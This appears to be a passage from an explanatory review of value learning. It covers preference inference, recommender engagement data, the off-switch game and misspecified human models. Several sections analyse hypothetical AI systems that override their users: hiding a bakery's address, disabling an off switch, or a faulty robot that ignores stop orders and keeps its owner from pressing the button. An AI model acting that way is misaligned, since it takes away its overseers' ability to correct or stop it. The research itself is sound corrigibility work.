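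An agent that knows only what a choice is worth to a person on average can't work out what it will be worth once the setting changes. Suppose a passenger's train arrives early on half the mornings and late on the other half, and each trip is worth 1 to her on average. She may value an early arrival at 2 and a late one at 0, or she may prefer to be late and value them at 0 and 2. Values of 100 and −98 fit just as well. If a new timetable makes the train always early, a trip is now worth 2, 0 or 100 to her, and the agent can't determine which from what it saw before.

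Skalse and colleagues proved a general version. For any set of numbers, some reward function fits everything the learner saw in the old setting yet gives exactly those numbers to every action whose consequences have changed. Even a small change in the setting can therefore remove all guarantees.

The theorem describes the worst case, and it requires that the reward can depend on how an action turns out. If the reward depends only on where she is and what she does, this particular ambiguity disappears. A sensible learner would also start by assuming that commuters dislike being late. It could watch her under several timetables, or combine kinds of evidence that are ambiguous in different ways, which Skalse and colleagues show can reduce the ambiguity. So a learner confined to familiar situations is fairly safe from this problem. Christiano's narrow agent is less safe, because he wanted it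 to pursue goals such as money as ingeniously as it could, and ingenious plans usually change the setting.

### Wants and ways of choosing

In the train example, the learner knew how the woman turns what she wants into what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a pair consisting of a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair explains her complete pattern of behaviour, π, if p(R) = π.

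Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Calling makes sense in both cases, though she wants to win in one and lose in the other. An assistant that saw weak cards in Bob's hand would have to tell her to call if she wanted the money, and to fold, or give up the hand, if she wanted Bob to win. Even this immediate aim, for a game that ends in a minute, is unclear from her choice. In practice a friend would find out which she wanted by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong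 and Mindermann reply that such a friend is already relying on many assumptions about how people work.

Without such assumptions, any reward function can explain the observed behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn it into that behaviour. Three of the simplest pairings of reward function and planner are also among the least useful.

| Pair | What it amounts to | Applied to a woman who eats cake |
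|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward | She eats cake for no reason at all |
| (p_g, R_π) | She wants to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Every bite is what she wants, and so is every cake she drops on the floor |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates cake and is perfect at defeating herself |

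When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Any pair that explains the woman's behaviour is enough to compute it, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each pair in the table is that description plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

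A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we take the account her friends would give of her and put one minus sign in front of her wants and another inside the planner, the two cancel. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as long, but in it she wants the opposite of everything her friends think she wants.

This argument depends on the programming language, because a program's length varies from one language to another, and in a language built for the purpose the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, take little code. They also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones. To be complete, it would have to state how much an irrelevant number changes the price people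 will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Their main conclusion holds even if this part is wrong, since a sensible explanation of the same length as the others would still be one candidate among several. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem either.

Excluding the useless pairs requires an assumption about people that no observation supplies. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that people usually manage what they set out to do, and another that someone who regrets an action probably didn't want it. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet they often agree about why a neighbour did something, so people must share many of these assumptions. The result is therefore less bleak than its title suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set of assumptions, together with enough data, would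 be sufficient.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the goal, so it also applies to narrow value learning. An agent needs normative assumptions to guess what someone wants for dessert, just as it does to guess how she wants to live, though the dessert guess might require fewer or less controversial ones.

### Cake on seven evenings in ten

Suppose the woman has an assistant that orders her groceries. It knows that she eats cake on seven evenings in ten and fruit on the other three, and that she often says she wants less sugar. At least three ordinary explanations of her behavior fit this record, and each would lead the assistant to place a different order for the next ten evenings.

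| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | What the assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves cake | Cake more than fruit | She usually takes what she likes best, and talks about sugar because people expect it | Ten cakes |
| She wants to be healthy but slips | Fruit more than cake | A craving gets the better of her on most evenings | Ten portions of fruit, and no cake in the house |
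| It is a habit | Nothing much either way, apart from a mild wish for less sugar | She eats whatever she is used to picking up on the way home | Fruit, though a cake kept for guests would do no harm |

More data would help identify a habit. If the assistant put fruit where the cake usually goes and she ate it without noticing, that would count against both love and craving. Those two are much harder to tell apart, because either might lead her to go out at ten at night to find a cake, enjoy it, and say afterwards that she shouldn't have. An observer will decide that she slipped if they believe her regret is sincere, or that she loves cake if they think it is politeness. Even a perfect record of everything she would ever do wouldn't settle which is right.

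For most purposes, an assistant should probably take her remark about sugar at face value, but remarks are behaviour too, so it still needs an assumption about when she means them. If it asks her at nine in the morning, she says fruit, and at ten at night she says cake. Following her latest instruction would mean choosing cake and following her calmest one would mean choosing fruit, so either rule already assumes which answer is the mistake. A corrigible agent can more simply ask her once how she wants it to treat late requests. If she tells it to ignore them, it can, and she can change the rule the next morning. The assistant then doesn't have to work out whether she loves cake, though this approach still depends on her standing by her morning answer.

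### Copying people and correcting them

An assistant could also avoid the question by copying what she has been eating and ordering seven cakes and three portions of fruit. Suppose it scores one point for each evening she gets the dessert she really wants. If she loves cake, copying scores 7, ordering only cake scores 10 and ordering only fruit scores 0. If she wants to be healthy and the cakes are slips, copying scores 3, only cake scores 0 and only fruit scores 10. Copying never scores lowest, but one of the other orders always has an expected score at least as high. Ordering only cake has the highest expected score when she is more likely than not to love cake, and ordering only fruit does when she is less likely to. At even odds, all three orders have an expected score of 5.

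An agent needs to separate a person's wants from her mistakes if it is to improve on her behaviour, even in a task as small as choosing dessert, but not if it only reproduces that behaviour. Christiano argued that an agent that improves on her behaviour must know which parts of it to discard, and that this knowledge comes entirely from its model of her errors, which he called "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't produce this error model by rewarding accuracy, because a model can predict decisions accurately without separating their good parts from their bad parts. He also didn't expect the error model to be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. If someone did find a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he thought it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue.

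Christiano nevertheless thought the problem was already solvable in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of error is nearly right. His example was driving from one place to another, which he contrasted with designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Drivers' goals are easy to infer because drivers nearly always get where they were going, and their errors are scattered around a good route. But smaller tasks aren't always easier to learn from. In the cake example, choosing a dessert is a smaller task than driving across town, but the person's preference is harder to infer because the errors, if they are errors, are all in the same direction.

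Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between copying and correcting more precise in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They study someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They assume only that her choices improve, so that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer sees what she picks but not how much she enjoys it. In the simplest setting, if the observer always predicts that her last choice is the best one, its total loss is at most one unit more than hers. An assistant in that setting can therefore help her find thrillers about as well as she finds them herself.

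But the observer can't learn how much she values each option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method of estimating these values, there is some improving viewer for whom the errors never shrink to zero. A viewer who has settled on thrillers stops watching everything else, so her choices don't show whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable. If thrillers become unavailable, the assistant doesn't know what to offer instead, as with the new timetable.

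Her choices can reveal more if she keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Suppose she picks each film with a probability that rises with its value, by the formula that described the train and the bus, and her estimates of those values improve quickly enough. Then an observer can recover the values by counting how often she picks each film. Skalse and colleagues found a similar result for people who compare two outcomes. Noisy judgements reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of a mistake shows how close the two outcomes are in value. But the observer needs to know the rule that produces the mistakes. An observer who assumed this rule would infer a precise value for cake from the woman's seven evenings out of ten, and that value would be badly wrong if she was giving in to a craving.

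The copying assistant also has a practical difficulty, because it means only to reproduce the woman's behaviour but changes the setting that produced it. Until now she had to walk to the bakery, and perhaps on three evenings in ten she couldn't face the walk. Once the assistant puts seven cakes in her cupboard, she may eat one every evening until they run out. She has never had seven cakes there before, so the record is little evidence of what she'll do.

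An assistant that corrects her runs a different risk. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person isn't fully rational, an agent trying to maximise what it believes she wants does better by overriding her choices. If it is sure that she is making a mistake, it has a reason to hide the bakery's address, or to change her so that she stops craving cake. This is a reason to build an agent that defers to her, since it can act on its beliefs about her mistakes only as far as she allows.

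### Building particular mistakes into the model

Researchers can make progress by stating which mistakes they expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who have false beliefs or who change their minds as a temptation gets closer. To represent temptation, they used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Under this rule, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. On day 30, the person switches to the $100.

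Evans and colleagues simulated people walking around a small map with restaurants. Alice sets off for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest path, which passes a donut shop, and she ends up eating there. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she would have gone to a closer branch. She is *naive*, meaning that she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to stay away from the donut shop.

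An observer who sees only that Beth ended up at the cafe learns that she likes it, but her detour also shows that she finds donuts tempting and would rather not give in. The woman with the cake might do similar things, such as crossing the road to avoid the bakery or asking a friend not to bring dessert. Noticing them would give an assistant a better reason to believe that she is slipping than watching any number of her evenings.

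In a further test, someone chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once. Under a model without temptation, this person prefers donuts and the cafe visit was a random error. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. When they showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent, give or take 7 points, also said the person preferred the cafe. That is close to an even split, so it is weak support for the cafe, but it does support the more modest conclusion that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what she values most.

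This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model contains the kind of assumption they said it would need. It treats what a person prefers before discounting as her real preference and the pull of the nearby donut as interference. Many people would agree, though someone who thinks life consists largely of pleasant evenings might not. The model can detect only the kinds of mistakes its designers built into it. Evans and colleagues judged the model partly by whether it agreed with human observers, and they named finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

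### What clicks show

Recommendation systems test narrow inference on a large scale. A system that picks the next post or film has a small task, an enormous amount of data and constant feedback. Many such systems treat a click, a reply or a long pause as a sign that the user wanted to see the item.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest hoped someone would take it away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, refilling the bowl would be fine. In their model, a user has an impulsive side that moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a thoughtful side that otherwise decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues count the thoughtful side's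 preferences as the user's actual ones.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose a user's thoughtful side wants ten posts per visit on average. Each post is worth 1.5 to her while she still wants posts and nothing afterwards, and reading it takes time worth 1 to her. The platform can change how gripping the posts are, which changes how likely she is to go on to the next one automatically.

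| Chance of going on automatically | Average posts per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

A platform that measures only visit length sees improvement from the first row to the second. In the third row, the user's thoughtful side expects each visit to leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app and the number of posts falls from 19 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to explain why heavy users sometimes quit suddenly.

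Now suppose the platform keeps the chance at 0.5 but publishes more posts that she cares about, so that she wants 13 per visit. Her visits still average 14 posts, but each visit is now worth 5.5 to her instead of 1. The platform therefore can't tell from the length of her visits whether it is showing her posts she values or posts she just can't stop reading. It has this problem even though its only aim in the model is to make her happy.

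Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this happens in practice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 regular Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

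Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings are spread). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with recent tweets, so on politics their behaviour conflicted with their stated wishes.

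Both effects on ratings are small. For most tweets, engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people say they want, but it fails for a type of content that provokes them. These results fit Christiano's view that narrow domains are manageable fairly well, but an average over the whole domain hides the cases where the inference goes wrong.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had said about them. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want may therefore have its own biases. Each person had only about twenty tweets to re-rank, half of them picked by the algorithm, so the experiment can't show how re-ranking would work on a platform with millions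 of posts. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

More recent evidence shows that some actions reveal much more than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in the posts in their feed, using a correlation from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those same accounts ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican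 figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that X's algorithm goes wrong by giving too much weight to replies. Likes and reposts tended to fit people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, presumably because people often reply to argue. Only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions were replies, but the algorithm has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers didn't test this explanation by experiment, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. If they are right, the algorithm is built on a simple but wrong normative assumption, that someone who replies to a post wanted to see it. A designer could fix much of the problem by counting replies differently, without any theory of the user's life.

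Platforms may also lack a reason to fix the problem. The young Americans in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that engagement measures persist because they suit the companies' incentives, not because they reflect what users value. Recommender systems are therefore an imperfect test of how well an assistant could infer what people want if that were its only job. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues is useful here because its platform has no other motive and still misjudges what people want.

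### Asking instead of guessing

If behaviour is a poor guide in the difficult cases, a system could ask people what they want. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured what asking adds, using data from MovieLens, a website that recommends films. In 2023 and 2024 the site asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues found 551 of these guesses, from 277 members, where the member rated the film at least a day later. They compared the guesses with predictions from the site and from stronger recommenders that they trained on up to 33 million ratings.

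| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films put in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 72% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |
| The site's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |

The guess also added information that the machines lacked. When Chen and colleagues gave it to a model that already had every machine forecast, the model's squared error fell by 26 per cent. A member's earlier guesses about other films couldn't replace it. The machines matched or beat the members on old films with many ratings. The trained recommenders were slightly worse than the members at ordering films, but that difference could be due to chance. Members rate only films they decided to watch, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the ones they avoided.

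However, 98.8 per cent of the 3 million questions that the site displayed went unanswered. An assistant that asked its principal about everything would presumably get no better a response, so it has to choose its questions. Chen and colleagues recommend asking about the specific item that the person is deciding on, and their results suggest that this helps most where there is little existing data.

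The wording of the question also matters. MovieLens asked people how much they would like a film, and they could answer accurately. The woman could probably also predict how much she would enjoy tonight's cake. If she is slipping, her answer will be high and accurate, and an assistant that acts on it will order ten cakes. To find out whether she is slipping, the assistant has to ask whether she wants to eat the cake, preferably before dinner.

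## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Asking the woman about cake before dinner gives the assistant better evidence, but the assistant still needs to estimate how often her answers are wrong. Every method of learning from people contains such an estimate, and none is exactly right. Some errors barely matter, but others lead an agent with a small and harmless aim to overrule her or to keep working on a task forever.

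### Why an uncertain agent waits for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure how good it would be for the person it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants only what is good for her, and switching off is worth 0 to her.

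Suppose the woman's agent has found a new supplier. With invented numbers, the deal is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Signing it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent waits and she judges perfectly, she lets the good deal through and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent thinks the deal is probably good, and it still does better by asking. In general, its incentive to wait is

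Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is what the action is worth to her, π(U) is the chance that she allows an action worth U, and E is the average over the agent's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. If she never makes a mistake, Δ can't be negative, because she only removes bad outcomes. It is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The agent then leaves the off switch alone without a special rule, because her decision to press it is evidence about what she wants.

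If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the deal is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. That is more than the 2 expected from signing without asking only while e is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4, the deal is as likely to be good as bad after she says no. Above 0.4, the agent would expect to gain from the deal even after she objects, so it signs without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the agent's own estimate of the chance that the deal is bad. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size, an agent that leans towards acting will wait only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. This is often sensible. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the rule depends on the agent's estimates of her chance of being wrong and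 its own, and either estimate can be wrong. The table shows what happens to the supplier deal when the agent misjudges her.

| Error rate the agent assumes | Her real error rate | What the agent does | Average result | Result of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Waits | 5 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | Signs | 2 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | Waits | 1 | 2 |

An agent that signs when it should wait can lose up to 4 on this deal, while one that waits when it should sign loses at most 1 if her judgement is at least as good as a coin toss. That is a reason to overrate her judgement when in doubt, though the balance reverses for an agent that really is right more than three times in four.

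Overconfidence about the deal does the same damage as underrating her. If the agent is 95 per cent sure a deal is good when the true probability is 60 per cent, it will wait only for someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, it signs without waiting and gets 2 on average instead of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it then gets less done, and this loss grows faster when it has more options.

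If the deal were worth +0.1 or −0.1, the agent would stop asking at the same error rate, and the damage would be a hundred times smaller. But lopsided stakes change that error rate. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that an action will gain 1, but the action will lose 100 if it goes badly. The agent should then wait for approval from anyone whose judgement is even slightly better than a coin toss. So an agent with an accurate idea of what could go wrong asks about dangerous actions and gets on with trivial ones, as most people would want. It fails to ask when it doesn't realise that an action is dangerous.

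The game also simplifies people, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only one pattern of error, in which a person goes wrong mostly when little is at stake. A woman who signs forty contracts a day without reading them doesn't fit this pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any pattern of error and any beliefs, on the grounds that the original assumptions were usually unrealistic. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics, all of which it has to get roughly right. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an agent of this type is sure to respect shutdown. Two of them, that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed, are hard to meet even in an office.

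The original game also assumes that the agent can learn about her wishes only from the switch. If it could learn from her emails, it might do better to disable the switch, read them, and decide for itself.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) instead considers an agent that treats both its goal and its own skill in pursuing it as settled. For that agent, people's power to overrule it is only an obstacle. This is true even if its goal is kind, because it can make an override less likely without hurting anybody. Clark accepts that an agent with well-calibrated doubts about its goal will prefer to defer if the person is rational enough. Researchers disagree about how often AI systems treat their goals as settled.

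### When obeying works better than inferring

The off-switch game has a single decision, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) gave a robot an order on every round. The robot could follow each order literally, or use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wanted and do that instead. They proved that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains, although it takes longer to learn from careless orders.

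Misjudging how careless a person is does no harm if the robot uses the simplest kind of estimate, which picks the preferences that make her orders most likely. Assuming too much or too little carelessness multiplies all of her estimated preferences by the same number, so their ranking doesn't change. The more sophisticated robot, which also takes account of what people usually want and would be the best possible if its assumptions were true, doesn't have this protection.

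Leaving out something she cares about is much worse. Suppose the woman's accountant has three free slots. Nine o'clock is the cheapest and needs the least travelling, eleven is the most expensive and needs the most, and ten is exactly halfway between them on both. She asks for ten because it is the only hour when no colleague has to cover for her. An agent that considers only price and travelling can't explain this choice, because however it weighs the two, nine or eleven comes out at least as good as ten. So it concludes she made a mistake and books nine.

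In simulations with ten possible actions on each round, a robot whose model lacked features that mattered disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that blindly obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended erring toward models that are too complex rather than too simple.

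An agent with a narrow task has some advantage here, because fewer things matter to a booking than in a life, and a designer could come close to listing them all. But the colleague who would have to cover is not obviously part of the booking. People take the rest of their lives into account when they make small requests, and a designer who thinks only about the task is likely to leave those considerations out.

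Milli and colleagues also suggested a way for the robot to notice that its model is too simple. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it would have followed each one had it been the first it received. A robot with the right features would nearly always have done so. If this one often wouldn't have, it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. In the accountant's case, the agent couldn't have explained the order for ten o'clock from the start, and after a few more like it, the agent would have stopped correcting her.

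### Errors outside everything the agent considers

That test works only if the rest of the agent is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) imagines a robot that can't tell a better action from a worse one, and always performs the worse one when it means to do either. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.) During the trial period, the robot repeatedly sees the person choose the better action. Its model predicts this perfectly, so it passes the test, and from then on it does the worse thing every time. If the better action is shutting down, it will ignore every order to shut down.

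In Carey's main example, a sign error leads a robot to ignore its owner's orders. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and it has to learn from its owner's orders which kind of person she is. In nine robots out of ten, the programmers have written the reward correctly. In the tenth, the error turns the −50 into +54. That robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes the risk whatever its owner says. One robot in twenty has both the error and an owner whom the risky action harms, and that owner loses 50. Even if all the other robots do as well as possible, the average result is −1.05, which is worse than having no robot.

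An off switch doesn't help by itself. Suppose the owner can order the robot to stop before the risky action does its damage. The order can change the robot's belief about which kind of owner it has, but stopping is worth 0 and going on looks worth at least 2 with either kind, so the robot keeps going. The theorem that favoured waiting no longer applies, because it requires the robot's beliefs to include the truth.

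Carey then tried programming the robot to obey the stop order without any calculation. The person supervising it can then ask for the safe action and stop any robot that does something else, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that knows it would have to obey looks for a way to keep her from ever getting the chance to press the button. A large reward for shutting down doesn't fix this, because robots that work properly would then shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected doesn't fix it either. It leaves the robot almost indifferent, so a trivial gain, such as using the button's parts for something else, is enough to make it avoid the button.

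A reasonable reply to the example is that a little doubt of the right kind restores all the good behaviour of the off-switch game. Suppose that the faulty robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its reward function has exactly this error, and that she gives a mistaken stop order at most one time in a hundred. When she orders it to stop, the probability that going on would leave her 50 worse off rises from 5 per cent to about 84 per cent, so the robot stops.

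But Carey argued that uncertainty makes a system correctable only if it covers everything that could possibly matter, including the system's prior beliefs, how it weighs the future and how it classifies its own actions. No computer can reason over all of that, so real systems will use shortcuts, which will contain mistakes. He preferred a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. The system would need some slight reason to keep the module and none to remove it. He thought this was feasible, though he didn't show how.

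The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two other approaches that don't rely on a model of the person. One is to adjust the reward so that the agent doesn't care whether anyone interrupts it, as in Carey's last attempt. The other is to build an agent that plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it.

Carey's argument doesn't depend on how ambitious the robot's goal is. If an agent that orders desserts for someone had a sign error in its model of her tastes, it would fill the house with the dessert she likes least, and it would take her refusals no more seriously than Carey's robot takes its human's. The damage is small only because the agent can do nothing but order desserts. If it could also spend money and sign contracts, the same error would do much more damage, and she still couldn't stop it.

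### Which wrong assumptions do little damage

Carey chose his error by hand. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines more systematically which errors in a human model spoil a learner's inferences from behaviour, even with unlimited data, and finds that the answer depends on the model.

A learner that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates no error in its model of the person. The usual alternative, the Boltzmann-rational model, assumes that people choose better options more often. A learner that uses it will correctly identify the best behaviour even for a person who follows a quite different rule, provided that she takes every option occasionally and the best one most often. If the learner must also rank the other ways of behaving, it can safely be wrong only about how noisy her choices are.

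The condition that a person takes the best option most often fails for a woman who wants fruit but eats cake on seven evenings in ten. It is more likely to hold for drivers, because their mistakes are scattered. Skalse and Abate thought that a model with no errors would never be realistic, except possibly in narrow domains.

A learner has to make assumptions about more than her skill. It also has to assume how much she cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones, and how her actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard models guarantees the right answer if either of these two assumptions is even slightly off. That result counted only an exact match as right, so in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they used a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. They proved that an arbitrarily small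 error in either assumption can leave the learner with a reward function almost unrelated to the real one.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a small error can grow. The commuter's reward function might include a bonus for reaching the platform, which she loses when the train leaves. Suppose she counts a reward one minute away at 99 per cent of its full value. A bonus of 990 on arrival and a penalty of 1,000 a minute later then cancel, so neither affects her behaviour. An agent that plans for her using 98 per cent values the penalty at only 980. It sees a gain of 10 in every visit to the platform, which outweighs the 1.39 by which she prefers the train to the bus. With a large enough bonus, even a tiny difference between the two percentages has the same effect.

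The theorem covers the worst case over all reward functions, including implausible ones in which a commuter receives 990 for reaching a platform. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer who rules out the implausible ones may avoid this worst case. They add that the designer must then be sure of not ruling out the true one. A modest aim can be an advantage here. Their earlier paper considers a person who gets a reward from only one event, such as arriving somewhere. The weight she gives to the future then makes no difference to which behaviour is best, so an error in it no longer matters in the same way. Many immediate aims, such as catching the 8.15, are roughly like this.

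Her aims in running a business, by contrast, involve trading this year's income against next year's, and economists' estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on learners that are wrong about which options a person had, as with the commuter who had never heard of the bridge. That mistake is sometimes catastrophic. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examining what it has learned, and combining it with other evidence about what people want.

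### Mistaking a means for an end

An agent that learns instrumental goals can make a mistake that has little to do with how rational people are. Marklund and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice shows only that she expects more good from the vegetables, and some of that good may come later.

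They separate the two with standard notation. The reward r is what a situation gives a person at once, and the value V is how much good she can expect from there onwards, compared with the average, if everything goes as well as possible. A learned reward function r̂ *conflates* the two if it is a blend of them:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The constants c > 0 and k change only the scale and the zero point, so they don't affect what an agent does. The number β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the agent treats everything that leads to good things as good in itself.

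Marklund and colleagues wanted to know whether a little conflation does only a little harm. It might even help, since the agent would get credit for following the steps a person would take. They tested this on an example with three situations, which fits the woman's business if each step is a week. In an ordinary week, the agent can either do nothing or look for a contract to bid for, with a 1 in 100 chance of finding one. Preparing the bid costs her 1. The agent can then submit the bid or go on preparing it. If the agent submits it, she wins the contract, which is worth 100, and ordinary weeks begin again. The general version replaces the 1 in 100 chance with ε and the prize of 100 with M.

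| Situation | Worth to her at once (r) | Value (V) | Learned reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing a bid | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Winning the contract | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent that always moves on spends about 100 weeks in every 102 on ordinary business, one on a bid and one on a win. That earns her 99 per 102 weeks, or 0.97 a week. Under the learned reward, this behaviour scores about 1.02 a week, while preparing the same bid for ever scores 3.9. So an agent that maximises the learned reward never submits the bid, and she loses 1 every week, the worst possible result in this example.

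With these numbers, an agent with a β of 0.020 still submits every bid, but one with a β of 0.021 submits none. Marklund and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any degree of conflation above a fixed minimum, however small that minimum is, if the prize is large enough and openings are rare enough.

They identify two features that make a task this sensitive. Its most rewarding situations arise only rarely, and it has situations that lead to something good and are easy to stay in, but are much worse than average in themselves. The rarity matters a great deal. The thresholds below come from a formula in their proofs, with the prize kept at 100 and only the agent's wait for an opening changing.

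| Average wait for an opening | Degree of conflation above which the agent never submits |
|---|---|
| 100 weeks | 0.02 |
| 15 weeks | 0.08 |
| 2 weeks | 0.58 |
| 1 week | None: it always submits |

An agent that books appointments many times a day is fairly safe from this trap, because the next booking is never far off. The risk is greater for work that brings a reward rarely and only after long preparation, such as bidding for contracts, finishing a thesis or selling a house. These aims are still instrumental, and we would expect Christiano's narrow agent to help with them.

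### Why learning from preferences produces the mistake

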